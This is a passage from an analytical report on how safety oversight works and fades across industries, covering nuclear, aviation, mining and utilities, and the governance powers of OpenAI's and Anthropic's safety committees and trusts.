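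INPO shares the scores with other chief executives but not with the public. The chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting about plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units and knew less about two of its coal-fired units. The comparison is useful because he was in charge of both kinds of plant, although a nuclear plant would get more of his attention even without INPO.

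Insurers reportedly also consider the scores when they set premiums, but outsiders cannot easily check how much a bad score raises them. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill was considering a similar system for offshore drilling, one that might share project evaluations with insurers and regulators.

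People disagree about why INPO works. Claims Journal credits the involvement of chief executives and tough private reviews, and plays down federal authority and penalties. But INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. Even two such cases give a chief executive who knows about them a reason to listen to INPO.

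| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accident that prompted it | Bhopal | Three Mile Island |
| Who checked members | Members themselves | Visiting teams |
| What chief executives learned about one another | Progress in following the codes | Results of plant evaluations |
| Last resort | Expulsion, not used by 2000 | Telling a regulator that can close the plant |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts reactors into five performance categories and requires any in the fifth to shut down. The American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025) reports that no reactor was in the worst three. This could mean that plants run well, that the NRC is lenient, or both.

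It is also hard to prove that INPO made plants safer. Executives from every US nuclear station take part, so there are no American plants outside the system to compare them with, and the scores are secret. Three Mile Island also led the government to tighten its own rules, so any improvement since 1979 has at least two possible causes.

Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, told Reuters that a similar body for oil would have to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority". It would also face problems that INPO does not. Only 26 utilities owned the nuclear sites, whereas offshore drilling has many more companies, using different technologies on rigs that move. According to Oil & Gas Journal, oil companies would also worry about revealing trade secrets, and their executives could face antitrust trouble for acting together. INPO probably owes some of its success to having few members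 with similar plants.

### Bans and production limits

A regulator's fine deters a company less if the company expects to avoid it. Suppose skipping some repairs saves a company $5 million. A fine of $21 million, the amount BP paid after Texas City, outweighs the saving only if the company has at least a 24 percent chance of having to pay it (5 ÷ 21). A ban costs the company more the longer it lasts, and if the regulator sets its terms well, the company can end it only by fixing the problem.

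Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority imposed such a ban in April 2021, after the security failures at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. It forbade TEPCO to move nuclear fuel there, so the company could not load a reactor and in practice could not run the plant. The regulator lifted the ban in December 2023.

TEPCO's outside committee could only advise, whereas the ban made better security a condition for restarting the plant. The ban was easier to impose than most because all seven reactors had been idle since 2012, so nobody lost electricity. The plant still had weaknesses after it passed the regulator's test, as the international security review found a few months later.

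The FAA restricted Boeing's output and its authority to approve aircraft. In January 2024, after the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet, it limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month. It kept that limit for 21 months and then raised it to 42. For much of that time Boeing built fewer than 38 a month anyway, partly because of a strike in autumn 2024, so the cap did not restrict output for the full 21 months. But it meant Boeing could not plan to increase production without convincing the FAA that its factories were in order.

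The restriction on certificates lasted longer. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to fly, and the FAA normally lets Boeing issue them on its behalf. The agency withdrew that permission for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) then announced that Boeing's weeks and its own had produced similar findings about quality, and returned the authority in full from July 20, 2026.

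This is a better test for ending oversight than most monitors have had. If Boeing's staff had been letting defects through, they would probably have recorded fewer than the FAA's inspectors did. But they knew the inspectors would be back the following week, so the test shows how they behaved while the FAA was checking closely. The FAA promised to continue its inspections and audits and to monitor Boeing's safety culture. A fair test of the reform would repeat the comparison in a few years, with little warning.

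### The oversight duty in Delaware law

Shareholders can also sue directors for damages. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors have a duty to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks and to monitor the reports. This is usually called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement but called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

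The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors can breach their duty of oversight by completely failing to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job and were not just careless.

For years, judges dismissed most such cases early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made that somewhat less likely for companies with an obvious safety risk. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report bad test results to directors. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food safety regulations and that managers had kept the board informed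 about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It held that these points did not show the directors had tried to oversee food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

Two years later the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Shareholders alleged that before the crashes, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it, and that directors then ignored the warning of the Lion Air crash. The judge ruled the allegations strong enough for the case against the directors to continue. The two sides settled that year, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

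Directors rarely lose such a case, and the need to prove bad faith is only one reason. Shareholders must describe specific failures before they can question witnesses or demand most internal documents, so they rely heavily on board minutes. Any money recovered normally goes to the company, and insurers often pay it, as they did for Boeing's directors. Shareholders also usually sue only after a disaster, because until then they have little harm to complain about.

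The oversight duty could still change behaviour without many judgments. Injuries fell at Delaware companies after the *Gantler* ruling, which is some evidence that legal risk matters. But the duty mainly encourages boards to set up a committee, meet regularly and keep minutes. In the terms used earlier, it rewards form and activity much more than authority or effect. BP's directors received safety data every quarter before the Macondo blowout, and would probably have satisfied the duty.

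### Regulators weaken too

If reforms last only while an outsider applies pressure, their survival depends on that pressure continuing. Regulators can weaken for the same reasons board committees do. When a decade passes without a disaster, legislators see little reason to pay for inspectors, and regulators' staff get used to warnings that have not led to harm.

People who examined the FAA have worried about its expertise. At a hearing in April 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, said that the expert panel on Boeing had questioned whether the agency could effectively oversee the company's safety management system (Cantwell, 2024, *Opening Statement*). She said it was time for a real safety management system "with teeth". She also cited a whistleblower's account of FAA managers overruling an engineer about the lithium-ion battery in the 787, which the agency later grounded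 after battery fires.

Javier de Luis, a member of the panel whose sister died in one of the 737 MAX crashes, told the hearing that the FAA could not expect to employ the world's leading experts, because they work at companies like Boeing. He said the agency needs people who can understand those experts and judge how a new technology affects safety, or its staff are just spectators. More inspectors in the factory would help with loose bolts but not necessarily with software such as MCAS.

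The panel had given Boeing six months to plan its response, but after the door plug accident the head of the FAA cut this to 90 days. That was encouraging, but it suggests that a regulator's attention to safety, like a company's, can rise after an accident and then fade. If both relax during years without accidents, the regulator offers the least protection when the company's own reforms are weakest.

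Offshore drilling had an even weaker regulator. Before the Macondo blowout, the Minerals Management Service both leased seabed to oil companies and policed their safety. Reilly said the regulator had been short of resources for years, according to Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010). In testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee, the commission's co-chairs called for reforms to ensure the regulator's political autonomy and technical expertise. The agency may always have been weak, because nothing in their testimony shows that it was once better. An agency that earns money from drilling has a reason to go easy on drillers from the start, and hiring more inspectors would not remove that reason.

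The commission's main proposal was therefore a structural change, a new safety agency completely separate from the officials who oversee leasing, as ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports. It also wanted the industry to police itself, because it thought government oversight would not be enough. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports one argument for having both, which is that no government body could match private companies' knowledge of their own operations. An industry body can supply some of that knowledge, and its members may still fear sharing the blame for another company's accident after the public has lost interest.

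Regulators also need to be checked. In November 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, who audits the department's agencies, announced an audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. According to the German article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026), the audit will cover the FAA's recently revised method for assessing manufacturers' risks and how it checks the systems manufacturers use to monitor their suppliers. The inspector general cited several earlier reports of weaknesses in the FAA's oversight and Boeing's production controls. The FAA had restored Boeing's full authority to issue certificates four months before the announcement, so the auditors could look at whether FAA inspectors still visit as often, and find as much, as they did when they shared the job of issuing certificates.

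## Whether reform works only after a catastrophe

Most of the reforms described so far came after people had died. A pessimist could conclude that companies adopt strong safety reforms only after a catastrophe, or that such reforms work only after a catastrophe, because until then nobody takes them seriously. The difference matters to a board that has not had a disaster, because it can still benefit from acting early if only the first conclusion is true, but would be wasting its effort if the second is.

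### The pessimist's argument

The argument for both conclusions goes roughly like this:

1. Before a disaster, directors can see what safety costs but not what it prevents.
2. They therefore pay for strong reforms only if someone forces them to.
3. Only a catastrophe makes anyone apply enough force.
4. So before a catastrophe, reforms will be absent or hollow.

The effects of prevention are hard to see. The average US coal mine has a fatal accident about once every 250 years, according to Brigham Young University's summary of a study by its researcher Peter Madsen. A manager who spends 20 years at such a mine has a 92 percent chance of never seeing a fatal accident (e^(−20/250)), so most such managers never learn from experience whether the safety budget achieved anything.

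Boards sometimes act before they are forced to. Pike River Coal set up its safety committee without an earlier accident prompting it, and many banks had risk committees before the law required them. But these examples don't show that acting early helps. The Pike River committee was weak, as a pessimist would expect, and nobody has shown that the banks' committees reduced risk.

The idea that reform needs a catastrophe is the easiest to dispute. The 2003 listing rules and the Delaware ruling on executives' duties both changed boards regardless of their companies' accident records, and injuries fell after the ruling.

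Mining law fits the pessimist's view better. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) lists three federal laws that each followed a disaster. The 1952 law came after an explosion that killed more than 100 miners, the 1969 law after one that killed 78, and the 1977 law after a fire that killed 91. But the fire was five years before the law, so outrage alone probably doesn't explain it. Laws that follow disasters can also achieve little. Congress passed another mining law in 2006, a year with two mine disasters, and the researchers note that it had no measurable impact on severe accidents.

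### What coal mines do after a disaster nearby

Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied how mines respond when a different mine in their state has a disaster. In their model, a mine divides its labour between digging coal and keeping people safe. Let c be what an accident costs the mine, w the wage, and g(A) the safety labour needed for each unit of digging labour to keep the accident rate at A. The most profitable accident rate is the one at which

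c = −w × g′(A)

where g′(A) is the rate at which the need for safety labour changes as the accident rate rises. (It is negative, because a mine that tolerates more accidents needs less safety labour.) In words, the mine adds safety work until preventing one more accident would cost as much as the accident itself. A disaster nearby raises c, because managers expect more blame and heavier penalties if they have an accident too. The mine should then become safer and produce less coal per hour worked.

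To test this, the researchers used quarterly records of US underground coal mines from 2000 to 2014. They defined a disaster as an accident that killed at least five people. Five accidents met that definition, two in West Virginia and one each in Alabama, Kentucky and Utah. The researchers excluded the mines where these happened and followed the other mines in those states for two years before and after each disaster, allowing for each mine's usual level and for national trends.

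In the second year after a disaster, the other mines produced 11 percent less coal per hour worked. Injuries that caused neither death nor permanent disability fell by 18 percent, and deaths fell by 80 percent. The researchers urge caution about the 80 percent figure because deaths were also unusually low in three of the eight quarters before the disasters. When they counted deaths and permanent disabilities together, they found no consistent change. An earlier version of the paper, *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining* (2015), estimated declines of 68 percent in deaths, 23 percent in lesser injuries and 7 percent in productivity, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

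The mines seem to have increased supervision rather than only telling people to be careful. A census survey covering four of the disasters suggests that the number of mine managers and supervisors in the state rose by more than 40 percent in the second year. However, inspectors did not visit the other mines more often or fine them more. Federal law required at least four inspections a year at every underground mine, so the mines were already under some pressure, but something else must have changed. Google searches for mining accidents rose most in the states where the disasters happened, which fits the idea that managers feared public blame.

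Safety gained this way was expensive. Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued the avoided deaths and injuries at $1.93 per hour worked and the lost productivity at $4.84, about 2.5 times as much. If deaths fell by only half as much as they estimated, the cost was about 4.5 times the benefit. But the calculation leaves out any reduction in the risk of another disaster, and disasters caused 68 of the 295 deaths in underground coal mines over the period. Raising the benefit from avoided deaths in proportion to include disaster deaths would bring the total benefit to about $2.44, still only about half the cost. The gap would narrow much further only if the calculation also counted the value of the mine itself, which an explosion can destroy.

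This supports the pessimist on one point, since managers who find safety expensive in quiet years may be right about their own costs. But it also suggests that fear makes companies spend more on safety without helping them spend the money well. The researchers mention that cheap measures, such as better risk management, might prevent many accidents, but that mines may not adopt them after a disaster because regulators don't reward such measures.

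### How quickly mines forget

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, asked whether mines learn from their own fatal accidents, from other mines' fatal accidents and from minor accidents. His data covered 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. He counted any fatal accident as a "disaster", so many of his disasters killed only one person. The table compares his results, as BYU reports them, with those of Gowrisankaran and colleagues.

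| Event | Study | What happened to accidents | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more deaths at another mine in the state | Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Deaths down 80% (probably too high), lesser injuries down 18% | Clear in the second year; no lasting effect |
| A death at the same mine | Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Lesser injuries down 14%; no clear change in severe ones | Second year |
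| A fatal accident at the same mine | Madsen | Risk of another fatal accident down 85% | Two years, then fading; gone after about five |
| A fatal accident at another US mine | Madsen | Risk of a fatal accident down 2.5 to 3% | Stronger after three or four years, then fading |
| A minor accident at the same mine | Madsen | Risk of a fatal accident down 7% | One year |

The two studies seem to disagree about how much safer a mine becomes after a death there. Madsen found a very large improvement. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no significant change in severe accidents, although inspections rose by 31 percent in the first year. But deaths at any one mine are so rare that their data could easily have missed a large drop. The mines also differed. Going by the counts in their paper, an underground mine had a fatal accident roughly every 30 years, compared with every 250 years for a mine in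 Madsen's sample. His sample therefore probably included many small or surface mines.

Both studies found that the improvement in safety was temporary. Madsen told BYU he was surprised that mines were just as dangerous four or five years after a fatal accident as they had been before it. He noted that 37 percent of mining employees leave each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, 40 percent of the employees present at the accident remain after two years and 10 percent after five, which fits the timing of the decline in safety fairly well. Fading outside pressure would also fit, and Madsen could not determine from his data why mines learn or forget.

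Neither study looked at boards, so they can't show whether a mine became safer because a committee of directors demanded it or because a frightened foreman checked the gas readings twice. But the pattern is evidence against the hope that a catastrophe makes reform permanent.

### The committee at Diablo Canyon

PG&E, whose power lines and gas pipeline caused many deaths, also runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast. The plant has had an outside safety committee for decades, though no accident there prompted it. In 1988 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator that approves utilities' prices, adopted a settlement over the plant's rates that created the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee.

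This is an imperfect example of reform without catastrophe, because the Chernobyl reactor had exploded only two years earlier and the negotiators may have had it in mind. Still, PG&E needed approval to charge its customers, which gave the regulator bargaining power.

Unlike the board committees at BP and Boeing, the committee has members whom the company's directors can neither choose nor dismiss. CPUC's *Resolution E-5460* (2026) sets out the arrangements. California's governor, its attorney general and the chair of its energy commission each appoint one of the three members, for staggered three-year terms. Candidates must know nuclear safety, and nobody who has testified for or against PG&E in proceedings about the plant may serve. The charter also limits members' investments in PG&E and any income or gifts from it. Members receive $10,800 a year plus $270 an hour for meetings and for other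 work beyond 40 hours. Electricity customers pay most of the committee's costs.

After 38 years the committee easily passes the test of form. A 2022 state law requires it to continue until all the plant's spent fuel is in dry storage. One member, Per Peterson, has served since 2004, and in June 2026 the CPUC put him forward as a candidate for another term. He knows the plant well, but it is hard to see a plant afresh after 22 years, and he also works part-time for a company that develops reactors.

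The committee is also active. It holds three public meetings a year near the plant, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026). The agenda for February 2026 included a report on the status of its recommendations, so it apparently follows up on them. Between meetings, members and consultants visit the plant. *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* (Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter, 2023) describes three days of meetings that covered an emergency exercise and long-range plans for equipment. The committee also looks at new hazards. At the February meeting, a consultant said he saw no significant safety concern so far in the plant's use of an AI search tool, but advised the committee to keep reviewing it.

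The committee checks critics' claims. An agenda published by Mothers for Peace, a group that opposes the plant, shows that three consultants reported to the committee on earthquake risk in October 2025. Their reports covered the arguments of the group's own expert, Peter Bird.

Its authority is weaker because it can only make recommendations, though PG&E must respond to its annual report and send the response to the legislature, the governor and the regulators, according to Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 712.1*. Any refusal is therefore public, a guarantee TEPCO's advisers didn't have. But the state doesn't always wait for the committee's advice. In December 2023, the CPUC conditionally approved running the plant for longer, while noting that the committee had not yet made recommendations on earthquake upgrades or deferred maintenance for the extension, Noozhawk reported.

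It is hard to find anything the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee has clearly changed. In one of its reports, the committee noted that plant managers were considering a search for gaps in the maintenance of ageing parts, and that this resembled one of its earlier recommendations. The committee may have influenced the managers, or they may have had the same idea themselves. One safeguard also grew weaker while the committee was monitoring the plant. According to the same passage, the plant had abolished its working group on ageing and replaced an annual assessment with a "periodic" one.

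The committee did not prevent a missed warning either. In July 2020 corrosion under insulation caused a leak that put one reactor's auxiliary feedwater system, a backup source of cooling water, out of service. The NRC found that PG&E had received reports about this kind of corrosion in 2009 and 2010 and had failed to screen them properly. The NRC's own inspectors, who had been at the plant throughout, missed the problem too. The NRC judged that the plant operated safely in 2025, but that reflects the NRC's oversight and the plant's staff as much as the committee.

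Diablo Canyon is therefore good evidence that oversight can last without an accident at the company. It is much weaker evidence that such oversight makes a plant safer, and the committee may have survived partly because it cannot stop PG&E from doing anything.

### Near misses as a substitute

A near miss could in principle warn a company as a disaster would, but without the deaths. However, managers can interpret it either as a sign of danger or as evidence that the safeguards worked. Those who prefer the second interpretation can treat the near miss as proof that their system is safe, as NASA's managers did when material came off the shuttle without causing a disaster.

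It is usually a mistake to treat a near miss as strong evidence that a plant's safeguards are reliable. Suppose an emergency valve is the last barrier against an explosion, and managers think it equally likely that the valve fails one time in ten or one time in a hundred. One night all the earlier barriers fail and the valve works. The managers should raise their probability that the valve is the more reliable kind only from 50 to 52 percent (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90)), because even the less reliable kind works 90 percent of the time.

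A near miss is only weak evidence that the last barrier is good, but it is strong evidence that the earlier barriers often all fail. Suppose managers had thought it equally likely that the earlier barriers would all fail once in 100 years or once in five. If they all fail in the first year, the managers should be about 95 percent sure that once in five years is closer to the truth.

Managers can wrongly take such an event as reassuring, because treating it as a warning costs money, while treating it as a success brings credit to the people who handled it. Nobody knows how often companies make this mistake, because the known examples come mostly from inquiries into disasters.

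Cooke proposes a system that encourages staff to report more incidents. He offers it as a way to reconcile the view that accidents are inevitable in complex systems with the view that organisations with the right habits can prevent them. In his theory, incidents will always happen, but a company that learns from them can make them less severe. This is plausible, but Cooke does not test it.

Madsen's result for minor accidents is the closest thing to a test, and it is discouraging. Minor accidents reduced the risk of a fatal accident by only 7 percent, and only for a year. But a minor accident is often a poor substitute for a near miss. A mine's managers learn nothing about methane from a sprained ankle, but they might learn much more from a gas reading just below the explosive limit, if anyone reported it.

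Fear of blame can also discourage reporting. Gowrisankaran and colleagues think that mines became safer because managers expected to suffer more for the next accident. Madsen wants investigators to focus more on what happened and less on whom to punish. They can both be right, because near misses, unlike explosions, are easy for staff to hide. It makes sense to penalise companies heavily for disasters while protecting workers who report near misses.

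### Whether one company's disaster can move the others

Disasters are the most common source of strong reforms in these cases, but outsiders can also gain leverage when a company needs permission for something valuable, as PG&E did. At Diablo Canyon, they won permanent access and a right to an answer, but no power to stop work.

Safety reforms can reduce everyday injuries without a catastrophe first. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite an experiment by Levine and others in which workplaces were chosen for government safety inspections at random, not in response to disasters. Injuries fell at the inspected workplaces, with no loss of sales or jobs. It is unknown whether the same holds for explosions and meltdowns. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar reforms at similar companies, some made before a disaster and some after, and nobody seems to have done this.

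A company may also be able to learn from someone else's catastrophe. The mines that improved in the study by Gowrisankaran and colleagues had not had the disaster themselves. Madsen's figure for other mines, a fall of 2.5 to 3 percent, applies to the whole country, so with about 39 fatal accidents a year, a 2.5 percent fall prevents roughly one a year. The 85 percent fall at the mine that had the accident prevents far fewer, because that mine would very probably have gone two years without another fatal accident anyway. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of the benefit of learning from a fatal accident comes at other mines, although a small error in adjusting for national trends could produce or hide an effect of that size.

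The effect weakens with distance from the disaster. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found it among mines within 200 kilometres, and much less clearly among those within 400. In other industries, it may depend on how similar companies think they are to the one that had the disaster. BP's drillers, for example, were slow to learn from a refinery explosion in their own company.

A regulator can make companies act on a distant disaster even after fear of it has faded. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, the NRC required certain US plants, including Diablo Canyon, to reassess their earthquake risk in detail. PG&E submitted its assessment in April 2018, seven years after the disaster in Japan. Managers at a coal mine would probably have stopped acting on a fatal accident at their own mine by then. A board that wants to use a competitor's disaster to make reforms should therefore move quickly,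 and put the reform into a law, a permit or a contract that its managers cannot change on their own.

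## What powers AI developers' oversight bodies hold

Diablo Canyon has a permanent safety committee because PG&E once needed a regulator to approve its prices. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was in a similar position in 2025, when California's attorney general set conditions for not objecting to its restructuring. Their agreement gave an OpenAI safety committee written authority to halt the release of an AI model. OpenAI's rival Anthropic relies on a trust that elects directors. Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have each promised the White House a board committee for AI safety. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. Their oversight bodies' formal powers are fairly easy to find out, but it is much harder to tell whether the bodies could use them against a determined chief executive.

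### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The first members were chief executive Sam Altman, three other directors, and five of the company's technical and policy leaders (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired general and new director, joined in June. Six of the ten members were then Altman or people who worked under him. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

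That arrangement lasted less than four months. Altman left the committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. The committee also gained the power to supervise safety evaluations of new models and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

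The agreement with California's attorney general, a memorandum of understanding, followed in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company and owns 26 percent of it. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the memorandum lets the foundation appoint and remove every company director. The safety committee, which is part of the foundation, can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

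The power to go beyond the company's thresholds matters because a company can meet its own targets and still be unsafe, as PG&E did with its tree clearance in 2020. On paper, OpenAI's committee is also stronger than the safety committees at BP and Boeing, neither of which is known to have had written authority to stop a project.

But the committee doesn't decide first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, works roughly like this:

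1. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone designated to act for him, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The Safety and Security Committee can intervene.

On this description, a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, so the committee's power depends on what it knows and when. Suppose OpenAI is about to release a dangerous model. To stop the release, the committee has to learn of the danger in time, understand it, vote to halt the release and ensure that the company follows its decision. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the committee has a 41 percent chance of stopping the release (0.8⁴). A legal document that guaranteed the last step would raise this to only 51 percent.

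Outsiders know little about how well the committee performs any of these steps. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little. She also worried that many of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial company's board, where the prospect of huge profits could influence them. She still thought the 2025 settlement was much better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants.

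Two appointments reduce the overlap. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, observes the commercial board without a vote. The committee can therefore learn what the commercial directors hear from him, as well as from managers' reports.

Christiano also brings knowledge of the specific hazard, which BP's and Boeing's boards had little of. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years, which he called subjective estimates. He did not think that OpenAI or the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. Some oil executives mistook a year without accidents for proof of safety, which a director with these views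 is unlikely to do. But the other members could outvote him. He also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but they can verify little about a committee that deliberates in private.

The memorandum is harder to undo than a committee charter, which a board can rewrite on its own, but it isn't permanent. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. Whether the committee kept its powers would then depend on who held office at the time and how much pressure they faced.

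### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's directors had used a much more drastic power two years before the memorandum, when they dismissed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Staff revolted and investors pressed for his return. Within about five days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

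OpenAI's board had an unusually strong legal position. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and Altman had helped design the structure that freed them from that duty. But the company depended on people who did care about its value, then more than $80 billion. Microsoft, its main investor, joined the campaign to bring Altman back, as did venture capitalists and employees who owned valuable equity.

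In this episode, the directors had legal authority, the right to make a decision, but turned out to lack usable authority, the ability to make it last when powerful people object. A charter or memorandum can grant legal authority, but usable authority also depends on who can leave, who can withhold money, and whether anyone outside the company will support the directors.

A later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the case is not an example of a board trying and failing to stop a dangerous AI model. Staff might have behaved differently if the directors had shown them alarming test results, or they might have been just as angry, because a long delay can also reduce the value of their shares.

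Halting a release is also a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, because managers keep their jobs and employees have to wait but don't have to choose sides. OpenAI's safety committee can also cite an agreement with a state attorney general, which the directors of 2023 could not. These are good reasons to expect that the committee can use its authority more easily than the old board could. The best evidence would be that the committee delayed a launch against Altman's wishes, the model was then made safer, and the committee's members kept their seats.

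### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. After the dismissal, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. But Anthropic also has an unusual structure, and the strength of that structure depends on details that changed when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026.

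Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may recognise a conflict of interest more easily than a dangerous test result.

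The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This protects them from managers who might want to replace them, but makes it hard for outsiders to correct a weak trust. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement might help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

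The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to overrule Amodei, or replace them with directors who would. Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that clearly required Anthropic to refer a release decision to the board.

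The trustees do get information. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for assessing catastrophic risks, Amodei and a Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to risk reports. The board and the trust then receive the reports with the reviewers' underlying feedback, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. That is better than the summaries of summaries that reached BP's directors, if the feedback includes the reviewers' objections. Before the share sale, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops' *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026).

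On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics. They held four of the seven seats, but one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, ending the majority after less than seven weeks. By October 7 the trust had not replaced him, so its appointees had three of six votes, and the chief executive could break ties. The vacancy ended the majority without anyone challenging the trust or changing its powers, much as a missing calendar date had been enough to weaken oversight at Pike River.

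### Who controls Anthropic after the share sale

A prospectus is the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling them shares. In its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company told investors that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the board. The word "generally" covers an important exception. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how the seats work:

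| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must agree to any appointment or removal |

HeadTopics expects the founders to control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on it. The trust can therefore choose four of the seven directors only if the founders' side accepts the fourth. If the two sides disagreed, the seat could stay empty and the board could split three to three, as it could have in the summer of 2026.

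The founders hold their 50.1 percent through a single special share that belongs to a company they own together. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each remaining founder gets one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides. Four people can therefore outvote all public shareholders on general matters. This protects Anthropic from investors like those who helped restore Altman, but it also means that if the founders stop taking safety seriously, public shareholders can't force the board to do so.

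Anthropic considers itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that a person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some requirements it introduced in 2003, including a majority of independent directors. Anthropic could meet that requirement anyway if the trust keeps its seats filled. But an executive such as Daniela Amodei could not normally serve on a nominating committee without the exemption. It is unclear how much this matters for safety, because the two studies of board independence and injuries reached opposite conclusions.

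The lawyers who drafted the terms of Anthropic's trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Shortly before the share sale, Fortune described a similar power that would let investors end the trust. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. Employees vote through special shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

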